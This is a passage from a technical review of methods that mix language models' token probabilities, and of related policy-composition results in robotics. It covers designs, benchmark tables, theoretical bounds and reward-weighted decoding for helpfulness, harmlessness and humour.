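This is a worst case, and it depends on which values the router has access to. If these included how well the experts themselves could finish from each prefix, the router could pick the right branch immediately. As in *FutureBridge*, a prefix is valuable only if the model that continues it can use it.

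The added logits remove the limit on which tokens the system can write, because a flexible enough router can turn any expert's distribution into almost any other, though training may not produce such a router. The paper's guarantee assumes that the combined policy stays within a distance $\Delta$ of the ideal one at each token, then uses the performance difference lemma to bound the total loss. Over $T$ tokens, this bound can be as large as $T\Delta$ of the maximum reward. With a distance of 0.1% per token, the loss over 400 tokens could be up to 40% of the maximum reward.

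### What the correction adds

The main experiments combined three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions. The benchmarks were arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), Python programming (MBPP and HumanEval) and instruction-following (IFEval). Accuracies in per cent were:

| System | GSM8K | MATH500 | MBPP | HumanEval | IFEval | Average |
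|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert | 86 | 36 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 42.6 |
| Code expert | 52 | 15 | 34 | 66 | 48 | 43.0 |
| Instruction expert | 74 | 27 | 36 | 52 | 67 | 51.2 |
| Whole-answer selection | 76 | 31 | 21 | 45 | 50 | 44.6 |
| Collab | 82 | 32 | 28 | 54 | 55 | 50.2 |
| One fine-tuned model | 75 | 26 | 36 | 58 | 72 | 53.4 |
| FusionRoute without added logits | 82 | 32 | 26 | 56 | 65 | 52.2 |
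| FusionRoute | 82 | 33 | 36 | 63 | 69 | 56.6 |

(The averages follow from the columns. The paper prints 46.6 for whole-answer selection and 53.6 for the fine-tuned model.)

FusionRoute has the highest average. Selection alone scores only one point more than the instruction expert, and the full version with added logits scores another 4.4 points higher, with nearly all of that gain in programming and instruction-following. This fits the argument that fixed experts aren't enough. But the version without added logits also lacks the second stage of training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the logits from that of the extra training.

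The fine-tuned model received the same training as the router but works without experts, so FusionRoute's 3.2-point lead over it is a fairer measure of what the experts contribute. The lead is also 3.2 points (42.6% against 39.4%) with three 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models as experts.

The result for whole-answer selection is weak evidence about mixing over whole outputs. In this baseline, each expert writes a complete answer and a separate reward model picks one. It scores 21% on MBPP, lower than any of the three experts. The reward model must therefore have picked wrong programs when a correct one was available, and running the programs to test them would have done better.

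The researchers also limited answers to 400 tokens. This limit is short for competition mathematics and may be one reason even the mathematics expert solves only 36% of MATH500.

### Learning how much weight each member gets

A system can also learn a weight for each expert instead of picking one. In *DLLG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the logits of several frozen experts from the Qwen2.5 family, using weights that a small additional model, the gate, sets at every token. To train the gate, they record whether each expert answers a question correctly on its own and attach these labels to every token of a reference answer. The gate reads the reference answer token by token and learns to predict the labels.

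An expert's weight therefore estimates its chance of answering the whole question correctly alone, rather than how useful its next token would be in a text that several models write together. The weights can still change within an answer, because the growing text gives the gate more information about the question. In one programming example, the mathematics expert had the most weight during the early reasoning, and the code expert gained weight as the program began.

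DLLG averaged 49.6% with three 1.5-billion-parameter experts over eight benchmarks of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Combining the same experts with equal weights gave 46.6%, the best method that picks one expert per question gave 48.3%, and merging the experts' parameters gave at most 38.6%. The best single expert averaged 41.0%. Learning the weights therefore gained about three points over equal weighting, and mixing experts within an answer gained about one point over choosing one expert per question.

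*PAIR* (2026) derives a fixed weight from a formula. It combines a "Reader" and a "Reasoner" at every token, and treats their logits as two noisy estimates of what a stronger model with the full context would predict. If the two errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is smallest when the Reader's weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{Reasoner}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{Reader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{Reasoner}}}$$

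where $\sigma^2$ is a model's average squared error. In practice, the method estimates each error from the model's KL divergence from the stronger model. The resulting Reader weight was 0.70 on HotpotQA and 0.83 on LoCoMo.

With this weight, the mixture's squared error is $\lambda$ times the Reader's, so on these assumptions mixing removes 30% of the Reader's squared error on the first task and 17% on the second. The benefit is smaller if the two members' errors are correlated. The formula also weights all logit errors equally, whether they affect the choice of a synonym or the choice of a method.

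### Handing over in the middle of an argument

Every token-level mixture relies on its models' ability to continue text they didn't write. Some studies test this ability without repeated switching by having one model take over another's reasoning.

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives one model a reasoning trace written by another and asks it to solve the same problem. Complete traces often helped the receiving model across three benchmarks. This is limited evidence that models can carry out each other's plans, because a complete trace may contain the answer. Partial traces are more informative because the receiving model has to do some of the reasoning itself. The study shows the traces a little at a time and finds that some reveal the answer early, while others give the receiving model a start it can build on. The benefit also depends on what that model could already do.

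Where the first model stops also matters. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cuts the first model's solution where the running total of its log-probabilities reaches 25% and 50% of the total for the full solution. Predictable tokens add almost nothing to this total, so each cut comes after a set share of the uncertain choices, however many words that takes. A second model, from the same family or a different one, then finishes the solution.

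The *R2R* experiments tested hand-overs between models at single tokens. To estimate that about 5% of tokens change the course of the reasoning, Fu and colleagues compared two continuations wherever the models' top tokens differed. One began with the small model's token and the other with the large model's, and the large model wrote the rest of the sentence or step in both. If the two continuations meant the same thing, the difference counted as neutral.

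The 5% figure therefore measures how often a large model fails to recover from a small model's token within the same sentence. In a mixture, each model has to continue from tokens it wouldn't have chosen, but the figure doesn't cover how well a small model continues from a large model's tokens.

### Comparing the designs

The table below compares each mixture with two baselines. The first is the member model with the highest average over all benchmarks. The second is stricter and uses the best member for each benchmark, as a perfect router would if it chose a model by question type. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

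| Mixture | Tokenizers | Members | Weights | Best member | Best member per benchmark | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE, Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 | different | unrelated | equal | 82.9 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
| The same with SAFE | different | unrelated | equal, at selected tokens | 82.9 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| UniTE, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 | nearly identical | unrelated | equal | 68.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
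| ThinkLogit | shared | one family | fixed | 35.0 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| FusionRoute, Llama | shared | versions of one model | learned | 51.2 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| DLLG, 1.5 billion parameters | shared | one family | learned | 41.0 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

FusionRoute and DLLG do much better than their best single member but no better than the perfect switch. Much of their gain could therefore come from recognising whether a question is about mathematics or code, which doesn't require mixing within an answer. DLLG's clearest success is on Code-R1, a programming benchmark, where it scored 20.0%, compared with 15.3% for the best expert and 18.3% for a method that picked one expert per question. Even this gain therefore comes mostly from choosing the right model for each problem.

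ThinkLogit is the only design that clearly beats the perfect switch, and the only one that subtracts a model. Subtracting the guide's base model cancels what the guide learned before its training in long reasoning, leaving mainly the effect of that training. An average or a product of the guide and the large model would also have included the small guide's earlier learning, which is weaker than the large model's.

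It's harder to tell how much each design choice matters, because the experiments usually change several at once. The evidence on tokenizers is the strongest, since SAFE keeps the same models and recovers the lost accuracy. DLLG's learned weights beat equal weights by three points in a direct comparison, though on small models. None of these studies varies how closely related the members are while holding everything else fixed.

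Zhang and colleagues come nearest by using their Qwen-based guide on large models from three other families, after matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. MATH500 scores rose for all three models, by up to 25.9 points for EXAONE-3.5-32B. But *When to Ensemble* reports 77.2% for that model on the same benchmark, and adding 25.9 points to that would exceed 100%. The unguided model must therefore have scored lower in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, and guidance may have partly corrected whatever lowered its score.

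The designs also differ in answer length. FusionRoute's answers stop at 400 tokens and SAFE's at 2,048, while ThinkLogit's average between 4,000 and 6,000 on the two competitions for which Zhang and colleagues report lengths. ThinkLogit is therefore the only one of these mixtures to have shown a gain on answers several thousand tokens long. However, halving the guidance strength lowered its score below the unguided model's on those two competitions.

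## Mixed policies that act over many steps

When a language model works as an agent, some of its tokens form commands that search the web, edit a file or move a robot. The result of each command becomes part of the next prefix, so a poor choice changes the problem the mixture faces next. Nobody appears to have published success rates by task length for an agent that mixes two language models' token probabilities. The closest experiment guides a single language model with a signal from a robot's controller. Most of the other evidence comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where researchers have combined policies step by step since at least 2009.

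### A language model guided by what a robot can do

*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write a robot's next command, such as "Go to red key". At each token, the method multiplied the model's probability by a score for the partial command in the robot's current situation. A separately trained controller carried out the finished command, and the language model then wrote the next one.

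The score looks ahead to the end of the command. "Pick up" should score highly if the robot can pick up any object, and the score should single out particular objects only once the command names one. In the maze experiments, the score came from the controller's value function. It estimated whether the robot could carry out the command, while the language model decided whether the command served the overall task. Success rates over 100 random mazes were:

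| Tasks | Length in steps | Language model alone | Guided, top token | Guided, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10–30 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | up to 80 | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Hard | over 100 | 54% | 78% | 88% |

The benefit of guidance grew with task length, so guidance errors did not build up enough to spoil the longer tasks. However, the hard tasks also had ambiguous instructions and required exploration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Each command was also only a few words long, and the system acted and observed the maze again before the next one.

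The study also compares token-level guidance with SayCan, an earlier method that scores every complete command on a fixed list by combining a language model's probability with a value estimate. SayCan succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guidance that took the top token and 60% for guidance with beam search. SayCan processed 114 times as many tokens as top-token guidance, and beam search processed about four times as many. Searching over a single short command therefore closed most of the gap in success rate between top-token guidance and SayCan.

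*Retrospex* (Xiang, Shen and colleagues) similarly combines a language model's probabilities with learned values, but it does so for whole actions, and the values come from a critic trained on the agent's past experience. None of these methods mixes two language models that might favour different plans.

### Averaging policies in text games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, averaged action probabilities in text games, using an agent that scores listed actions instead of writing text. One member was trained to win points. The other was a classifier that favours actions without a chosen kind of ethical violation, such as deception. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to a random player's score of 100:

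| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Equal-weight average | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |

The averaged policy kept only a fifth of the trained agent's lead over the random player, while the agent trained with a penalty kept almost nine-tenths and committed only slightly more violations overall. Averaging did better on the violation it targeted. For deception, it lowered the score from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a penalty.

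The averaging rule may explain much of the lost score. If all the actions look equally harmless, the classifier gives them equal probabilities, so an equal-weight mixture picks a random action half the time. Multiplying the agent's probabilities by the classifier's instead would leave the agent's behavior unchanged in that situation.

An average is equivalent to picking a member at random for each step, as Fu and colleagues showed for tokens, so each member also has to cope with the other's next move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studies this problem in chess, with a strong and a weak engine sharing one side's moves at random. The strong engine has to prepare for its weaker partner to move next. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing the same in a team format, often picking sub-optimal moves because they suit a weaker partner. The members of a token-level mixture usually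 haven't been trained to allow for each other's choices.

### Averaging values multiplies policies

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, worked out how much reward a step-by-step product can lose. They used soft value functions, which count a bonus for randomness along with future reward. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the soft value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for reward $r_k$. With the bonus at unit strength, the best policy for that reward is $\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q_k(s,a)}$. Averaging two value functions therefore has the same effect as averaging two models' logits:

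$$e^{\frac12 (Q_1 + Q_2)} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}$$

which is the equal-weight product of the two policies. The goal is to maximise the average reward, $\frac12(r_1+r_2)$. If $Q^*$ is the true optimal value for that goal and $\bar Q$ the average of the two value functions, then

$$\bar Q(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; \bar Q(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

$$C(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s'),\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big) + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\Big]$$

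Here $\gamma$ is the discount per step, $s'$ is the next state and $D_{1/2}$ is a Rényi divergence, which is zero where the policies agree. The average value is never too low, because it is calculated as if the robot could achieve the best future for each reward at the same time. $C$ is an upper bound on the overestimate, calculated by adding up the policies' disagreement along the worst possible future.

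A second result covers the reward that the mixed policy actually earns. Its value is at least $Q^* - L$, where

$$L(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',a') + L(s',a')\big]$$

and $a'$ comes from the mixed policy. This limit can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 in every state and $\gamma$ is 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Then $C$ is 0.99 and $L$ is 98. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible total is 100, so the guarantee is almost empty. Haarnoja and colleagues themselves call the bound "likely quite loose".

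Their experiments went much better than this worst case. In simulation, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another pushed it to a given vertical position. The products of these policies missed three combined targets by 0.09 to 0.15 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined tasks. The policies were easy to combine because neither one's goal depended on the coordinate the other controlled.

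On a real robot arm, they combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle, and tested the combined policy and each original policy in ten trials. The combined policy stacked the blocks every time without hitting the obstacle. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three trials, while the avoidance policy alone never stacked them. The avoidance policy had also been rewarded in training for moving towards the target block, so the two original policies largely moved the arm towards the same place.

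### Correcting for future disagreement

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an exact correction. For a combined reward $b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_2$ and a unit-strength randomness bonus, they proved that

$$Q^* = b\,Q_1 + (1-b)\,Q_2 - C_b$$

$$C_b(s,a) = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a' \mid s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a' \mid s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C_b(s',a')}\Big]$$

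The correction is large for an action that leads to states where the policies disagree. For ordinary text generation, with no discounting, $e^{-C_b}$ is exactly the overlap factor that a token-level product leaves out.

Their grid-world tests show when the correction matters. When one policy is trained to go left and the other to go up, the uncorrected product moves diagonally and does well on both tasks. When the policies are trained to go left and right, it fails to commit to either direction. In a third test, called "tricky", one corner has a separate reward of 1 for each task, and the opposite corner has a shared reward of 0.75 for both. With equal weights, each separate reward is worth only 0.5, while the shared reward is worth 0.75. Both policies and their uncorrected product still head for the separate rewards, and only the corrected policy goes to the shared one.

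The results were similar for a simulated point mass, a five-joint arm, a jumping ball and an ant-like robot. The corrected policy usually found the shared reward, and the uncorrected product did not. Another method estimates how well each existing policy would do on the new task if it continued alone, then favours actions with the highest estimate. If the estimates are exact, this method does at least as well as the better existing policy. It found the shared reward with the ball and the ant but usually missed it with the arm. *Collab* applies much the same idea to language models.

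The correction has to be learned, and Hunt and colleagues note that this becomes much harder with more than two tasks. The proof also assumes that each member is optimal for its own reward.

### Problems for which composition is exact

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, identified control problems that need no such correction. The controlled system has a natural behaviour, given by transition probabilities $p(x' \mid x)$, and the controller pays a cost equal to its KL divergence from that behaviour. All the component problems share the same natural behaviour and running costs, and differ only in their final costs $f_k$. If $v_k(x)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $x$ onwards, define $z_k(x) = e^{-v_k(x)}$. The best controller for the composite final cost

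$$f = -\log \sum_k w_k\,e^{-f_k}$$

is then an average of the component controllers, with weights

$$m_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,z_j(x)}$$

The proof works because $z_k$ satisfies a linear equation, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Each controller's weight changes with the state. If two targets start with equal $w_k$ and the first now costs 3 units less to reach, its controller has 95% of the weight. In a simulated arm with two distant targets, the composite controller went to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand.

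Fine-tuning a language model for a final reward with a KL penalty fits this description, with the reference model as the natural behaviour. Todorov's rule then gives the whole-output average, for suitable starting weights. However, its combined goal roughly amounts to satisfying at least one objective rather than both. Suppose two tests each have a cost of 0 if passed and 5 if failed, with weights of one half. Passing only one test has a composite cost of 0.69, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary average of the costs.

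*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) extends the theory to a family of problems with a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, adding value functions is exact for a weighted sum of final costs. Todorov's formulas correspond to $\alpha = 0$, so the usual KL penalty still requires a correction.

### Two safe routes and a collision

In shared control, a person and an automatic planner steer the same machine, often through a weighted average of their commands. If the person steers 30 degrees left to avoid an obstacle straight ahead and the planner steers 30 degrees right, the equal-weight average goes straight into it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) warns that this can happen even in scenes where nothing else moves. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) attributes part of the problem to the planner choosing its route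 without considering the person's. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that such blending is still among the most widely used methods.

Averaging the two policies' probabilities makes going straight less likely than multiplying them does. Suppose each policy gives its preferred side a probability of 98%, and gives the other side and straight ahead 1% each. A policy that averages these probabilities goes straight 1% of the time. One that uses their equal-weight product goes straight 4.8% of the time, because normalising raises the probability of the one option on which the two policies agree.

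A vehicle that follows averaged probabilities can still collide over several steps because it can switch between the two routes, just as an averaged text can switch between Ls and Rs. If the vehicle moves one unit left or right at random on each of ten steps, it ends within two units of the centre line 66% of the time, although either policy alone would have moved it ten units away.

There is no midpoint between two tokens, so a mixture can't average "left" and "right" into "straight". The collision therefore has no direct equivalent for a single token, but a text can still combine parts of two sound methods into a wrong answer, as in the yogurt problem.

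### Composed diffusion policies

With continuous actions, even a product of policies can act like an average of their commands. If two policies have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, one centred on left and the other on right, their equal-weight product peaks in the middle. Diffusion policies can represent several peaks. They start with random noise and refine it in stages into a short sequence of actions, using a score that points towards more probable sequences at each stage.

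Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, took a weighted average of two policies' scores at each stage of refinement, which steers towards actions that both policies consider likely. The first three rows below cover four simulated tasks and the last covers six tasks with two robot arms. "Best per task" is the average from using whichever member did better on each task. Success rates in per cent were:

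| Members | Weaker | Stronger | Best per task | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy and Mamba Policy | 29.6 | 39.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 |
| Florence Policy-F and Flow Policy | 59.9 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| π0 and Flow Policy | 59.9 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| RDT and a point-cloud diffusion policy | 40 | 65 | 65 | 72 |

On a real robot, a mixture of a camera-based policy and a point-cloud policy placed bottles successfully in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7 and 11 for the two policies alone. The mixture cleaned a table in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 12 and 7.

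Many of the average gains in simulation are small and may be inflated, because the researchers ran each task at a range of weights and kept the best. If nine weights all have a true success rate near 60% and each gets 100 trials, the highest measured rate will be about seven points too high. The gain on a cup-placing task is too large to explain this way, since the members succeeded 42% and 62% of the time and a mixture reached 86%. But mixing could also do harm. When one member never hit a block with a hammer and the other succeeded 76% of the time, the best mixture tested reached only 61%.

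Cao and colleagues also tried weights that change during refinement. For Diffusion Policy and Mamba Policy, a rule meant to enforce agreement raised the average to 64.9%, and a rule meant to follow either member raised it to 63.8%. Since opposite rules gave almost the same gain, the benefit probably comes from something they share, such as recalculating the weights at each stage.

Their theory shows that averaging two imperfect scores can reduce the error, and that a smaller error gives a tighter bound on the refined actions. It covers the refinement of one action sequence, not the many decisions a robot makes as its surroundings change. In some of their tests, the policies produced 8 or 16 actions at a time. The robot could therefore follow one plan for several actions before choosing again, whereas a token-level mixture chooses again at every token.

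### From robots to language-model agents

The left and right policies in the grid world depended only on the current position, but both members of a language-model agent can condition on a written plan such as "I will fix the parser first". If both follow the plan, the divergence in Haarnoja and colleagues' bound falls. If one member keeps favouring another goal, the mixture can go back and forth as the grid-world product did.

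Tool use complicates the choice of target because the agent doesn't control what a tool returns. Suppose a tool call leads to a state with an overlap factor of 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while another action always leads to 0.3. A product over complete histories, including the tool's replies, averages the factors for the tool call to get 0.505, so the call ranks higher. Hunt and colleagues' formula averages their logarithms, which gives the call a factor of only 0.1, so the other action ranks higher. The first calculation overvalues the call because it gives extra weight to histories in which the tool returned a favourable result. In an unpredictable environment, the whole-output product is therefore no longer the best policy for the combined reward, even if each member is optimal for its own reward.

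An agent also cannot use some corrections that work for text. Sequential Monte Carlo and backtracking can revise a command before the agent carries it out, but neither can take back an email the agent has already sent. Unless the agent can rehearse its actions in a simulator, it has to estimate future disagreement before it acts.

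## Experiments on combining models trained for different values

If several models start from the same reference model and each is trained on a different reward with a KL penalty, multiplying their probabilities adds their rewards. We can therefore state in advance what the combined model is optimized for, which we can't do for most token-level mixtures.

### Why multiplying models adds their rewards

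Let $\pi_0$ be the reference model, $r_i$ the reward for member $i$ and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. As with the reward-guided targets described earlier, the best policy for that reward is the reference reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

$$p_i(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}}{Z_i}$$

Now take the whole-output product with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The constants $Z_i$ don't depend on the response $y$, so they disappear into the normaliser, and the powers of $\pi_0$ add up to one:

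$$\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)\Big)$$

This is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards, with the same reference and penalty, and it needs no further training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The helpfulness reward is 2 for the detailed answer, 1.5 for the cautious answer and 0 for the refusal. The harmlessness rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2, in the same order.

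| | Detailed answer | Cautious answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Trained for harmlessness | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Equal-weight product | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Equal-weight average | 37% | 27% | 37% |

The product favours the cautious answer, which neither member ranks first, because its mean reward of 1.5 is higher than the others' mean of 1. The average has no such justification. The derivation also requires the same $\beta$ for every member. A member trained with half the penalty would have its reward counted double.

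The KL penalty keeps the text fluent, and it also preserves information needed to combine the models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no penalty and four possible responses. Model 1 always writes one response and model 2 always writes another. Each of these earns 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, averaging 0. Of the two remaining responses, one earns 0.5 on both rewards, making it the best compromise, and the other earns 0. Swapping the rewards of those two responses would change which one is best but would not change the trained models, so no rule that uses only the models can identify the best one. With a KL penalty, each model keeps some probability on every response, and those probabilities depend on how much reward the response earns.

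The merging rule depends on the penalty used in training. For example, reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes Shi and colleagues' decoding rule from a weighted geometric mean to a weighted harmonic mean.

### From complete responses to the next token

Shi and colleagues avoid computing the whole-output product's normaliser by searching for one good response instead of sampling. Among the responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, they look for the one that has the highest probability under the reference model.

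They prove that the response with the highest product of member probabilities solves this problem for some threshold. Suppose another response had at least as much weighted reward and a higher probability under the reference. Its product would then be higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first response has the highest product. The normaliser doesn't affect which response comes first. The threshold in this proof is the winning response's own reward, so a user can't set it in advance.

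Finding that response would still mean searching all possible texts. Multi-objective decoding, the method they propose, instead writes the most likely token under the token-level product at each step. The exact choice would be

$$\arg\max_v\; \prod_i p_i(v \mid s)^{w_i} \times \max_c \prod_i p_i(c \mid s,v)^{w_i}$$

and the greedy rule leaves out the second factor. That factor is the overlap factor with the sum over completions replaced by its largest term. Shi and colleagues say that the shortcut costs little performance, but they also list it among the method's limitations. Their main experiments compare it with other ways of combining models rather than with an exact search.

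### What multi-objective decoding achieved

The main test used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The same reward models that supplied the training signal also scored the results. With equal weights, the scores were:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
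| Harmlessness model | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Merged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The reported 12.8% improvement over merging is the difference between 0.44 and 0.39. The percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero, so adding 1 to every score would shrink it to 3.6% without changing any response. Merging did better at three of the ten weightings tested, and all three gave helpfulness at least as much weight as any other goal.

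The humour model and the harmlessness model each have a higher mean reward alone than the mixture does. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the product should maximise reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference, and a single member may score higher by moving further away. But greedy decoding provides no sampling distribution from which to measure that distance, so Shi and colleagues could only offer example texts as evidence that the mixture stays close. The mixture is more balanced than its members, scoring above zero on all three rewards.

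The alternative to mixing is to train a new model directly on the weighted reward, which takes more compute. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored for quality and faithfulness, the mixture generally did better than models trained this way. Direct training should in theory reach the same optimum, so this suggests that the training fell short of it. For harmlessness and humour, direct training did better than the mixture.

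A second experiment went well beyond the theory. It combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. The members therefore didn't share a reference model, and the coding model had learned from examples rather than a reward. Apart from toxicity on the Toxigen benchmark, higher scores are better:

| Model or weights (code, safety, quality) | Programming | Arithmetic | General reasoning | Toxicity |
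|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The reported gains of 7.9% to 33.3%, with toxicity close to zero, come from the last row and are relative to the code model alone. The 33.3% gain is in arithmetic, where both of the larger members beat the mixture. The mixture beat all three members on general reasoning and programming. With equal weights, its programming score fell below every member's, so a mixture can improve on its members in one skill while doing worse than them in another.

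Reversing the sign of this kind of arithmetic can weaken safety training instead of strengthening it.

### When the members fall short of their own goals

No real model is exactly optimal for its reward. Shi and colleagues bound the damage for the whole-output product. Let $L$ be the largest difference, over all complete responses, between a member's log-probability and that of the ideal policy for its reward. Let $C$ limit the KL divergence of the reference from each member and from each ideal policy. The product then falls short of the best combined policy by at most

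$$2\,e^{C} L$$

measured in units of $\beta$. They describe $C$ as small, because developers stop training before a model moves far from its reference. But both quantities refer to complete responses and usually grow with length. If each grows by 0.01 per token, the limit is 5.4 for a response of 100 tokens and about 440,000 for one of 1,000 tokens. The bound also doesn't cover the greedy rule.

The researchers stopped training three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models early and combined them with equal weights, repeating this for four training penalties. The mixture had a higher average score than a model made by merging their parameters each time, but it beat its best member only twice. With the usual KL penalty, the mixture scored 59.5, compared with 59.0 for the best member and 57.8 for the merged model.

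Merging can be harmed by differences between models' parameters that don't affect their outputs. For example, reversing the signs of two sets of parameters in an attention layer can leave a model's output unchanged, because the signs cancel. But when Shi and colleagues did this to one of two models before merging them, the merged model did noticeably worse. Mixing outputs avoids this problem because it depends only on the models' probabilities.

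### Choosing weights so that no goal loses badly

Someone has to decide how much each reward counts. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, choose the weights by trying to make the worst-served goal as well off as possible. They first put the rewards on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each one for every prompt, so that

$$p_k(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{\tilde r_k(y)/\beta}$$

holds without a normaliser, where $\tilde r_k$ is the adjusted reward. They then prove that the policy with the best worst-case score is again a whole-output product. Its weights are those that make the average of $\log Z$ over prompts as low as possible, where $Z$ is the product's normaliser.

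Substituting the adjusted reward into the objective gives goal $k$ a score of $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_k)$. The method therefore finds the policy that minimizes the largest divergence from any member. This treats the members equally, but it doesn't necessarily give each group of users an equal amount of what it wants.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and three goals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each system's responses with those of the reference model. The table gives the percentage of wins, leaving out ties:

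| Penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | Merged parameters | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | Training on the lowest reward | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| | Product with learned weights | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | Merged parameters | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Training on the lowest reward | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
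| | Product with learned weights | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

The product has the highest minimum in both settings, but it beats the reference model on all three goals only with the stronger penalty. With the weaker penalty, it loses to the reference on helpfulness more often than it wins. A stronger penalty keeps the members closer to the reference, and so probably to one another, which makes them easier to combine.

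The weaker penalty also led to a weight of almost zero for the humour model, because the harmlessness model already earned a high humour reward. A mixture can therefore earn a high reward for a goal even when the model trained for that goal has a weight of zero.

### Turning alignment up and down

The sum-of-rewards derivation also covers a mixture of an aligned model and its reference, because we can treat the reference as a model trained on a reward of zero. With weight $\lambda$ on the aligned model and $1-\lambda$ on the reference, the whole-output product is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$. This is the policy that training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would ideally produce. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 imitates training with half the penalty, and setting it to 0.5 imitates training with twice the penalty.

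Decoding-time realignment applies this rule one token at a time. Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training separate models at the penalties the mixture was meant to imitate. In a simple case, they rewarded a small summarisation model for writing between 40 and 50 tokens. The mixtures and the retrained models produced summaries of similar lengths.

They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts according to human preferences. For each of several values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, the language model PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixtures stayed close to those of the retrained models, including at values above 1, and both sets of win rates indicated that the original penalty had been too strong. This is good evidence that a token-level product can substitute for retraining when the texts are short, although similar win rates don't show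 that the two systems write the same distribution of texts.

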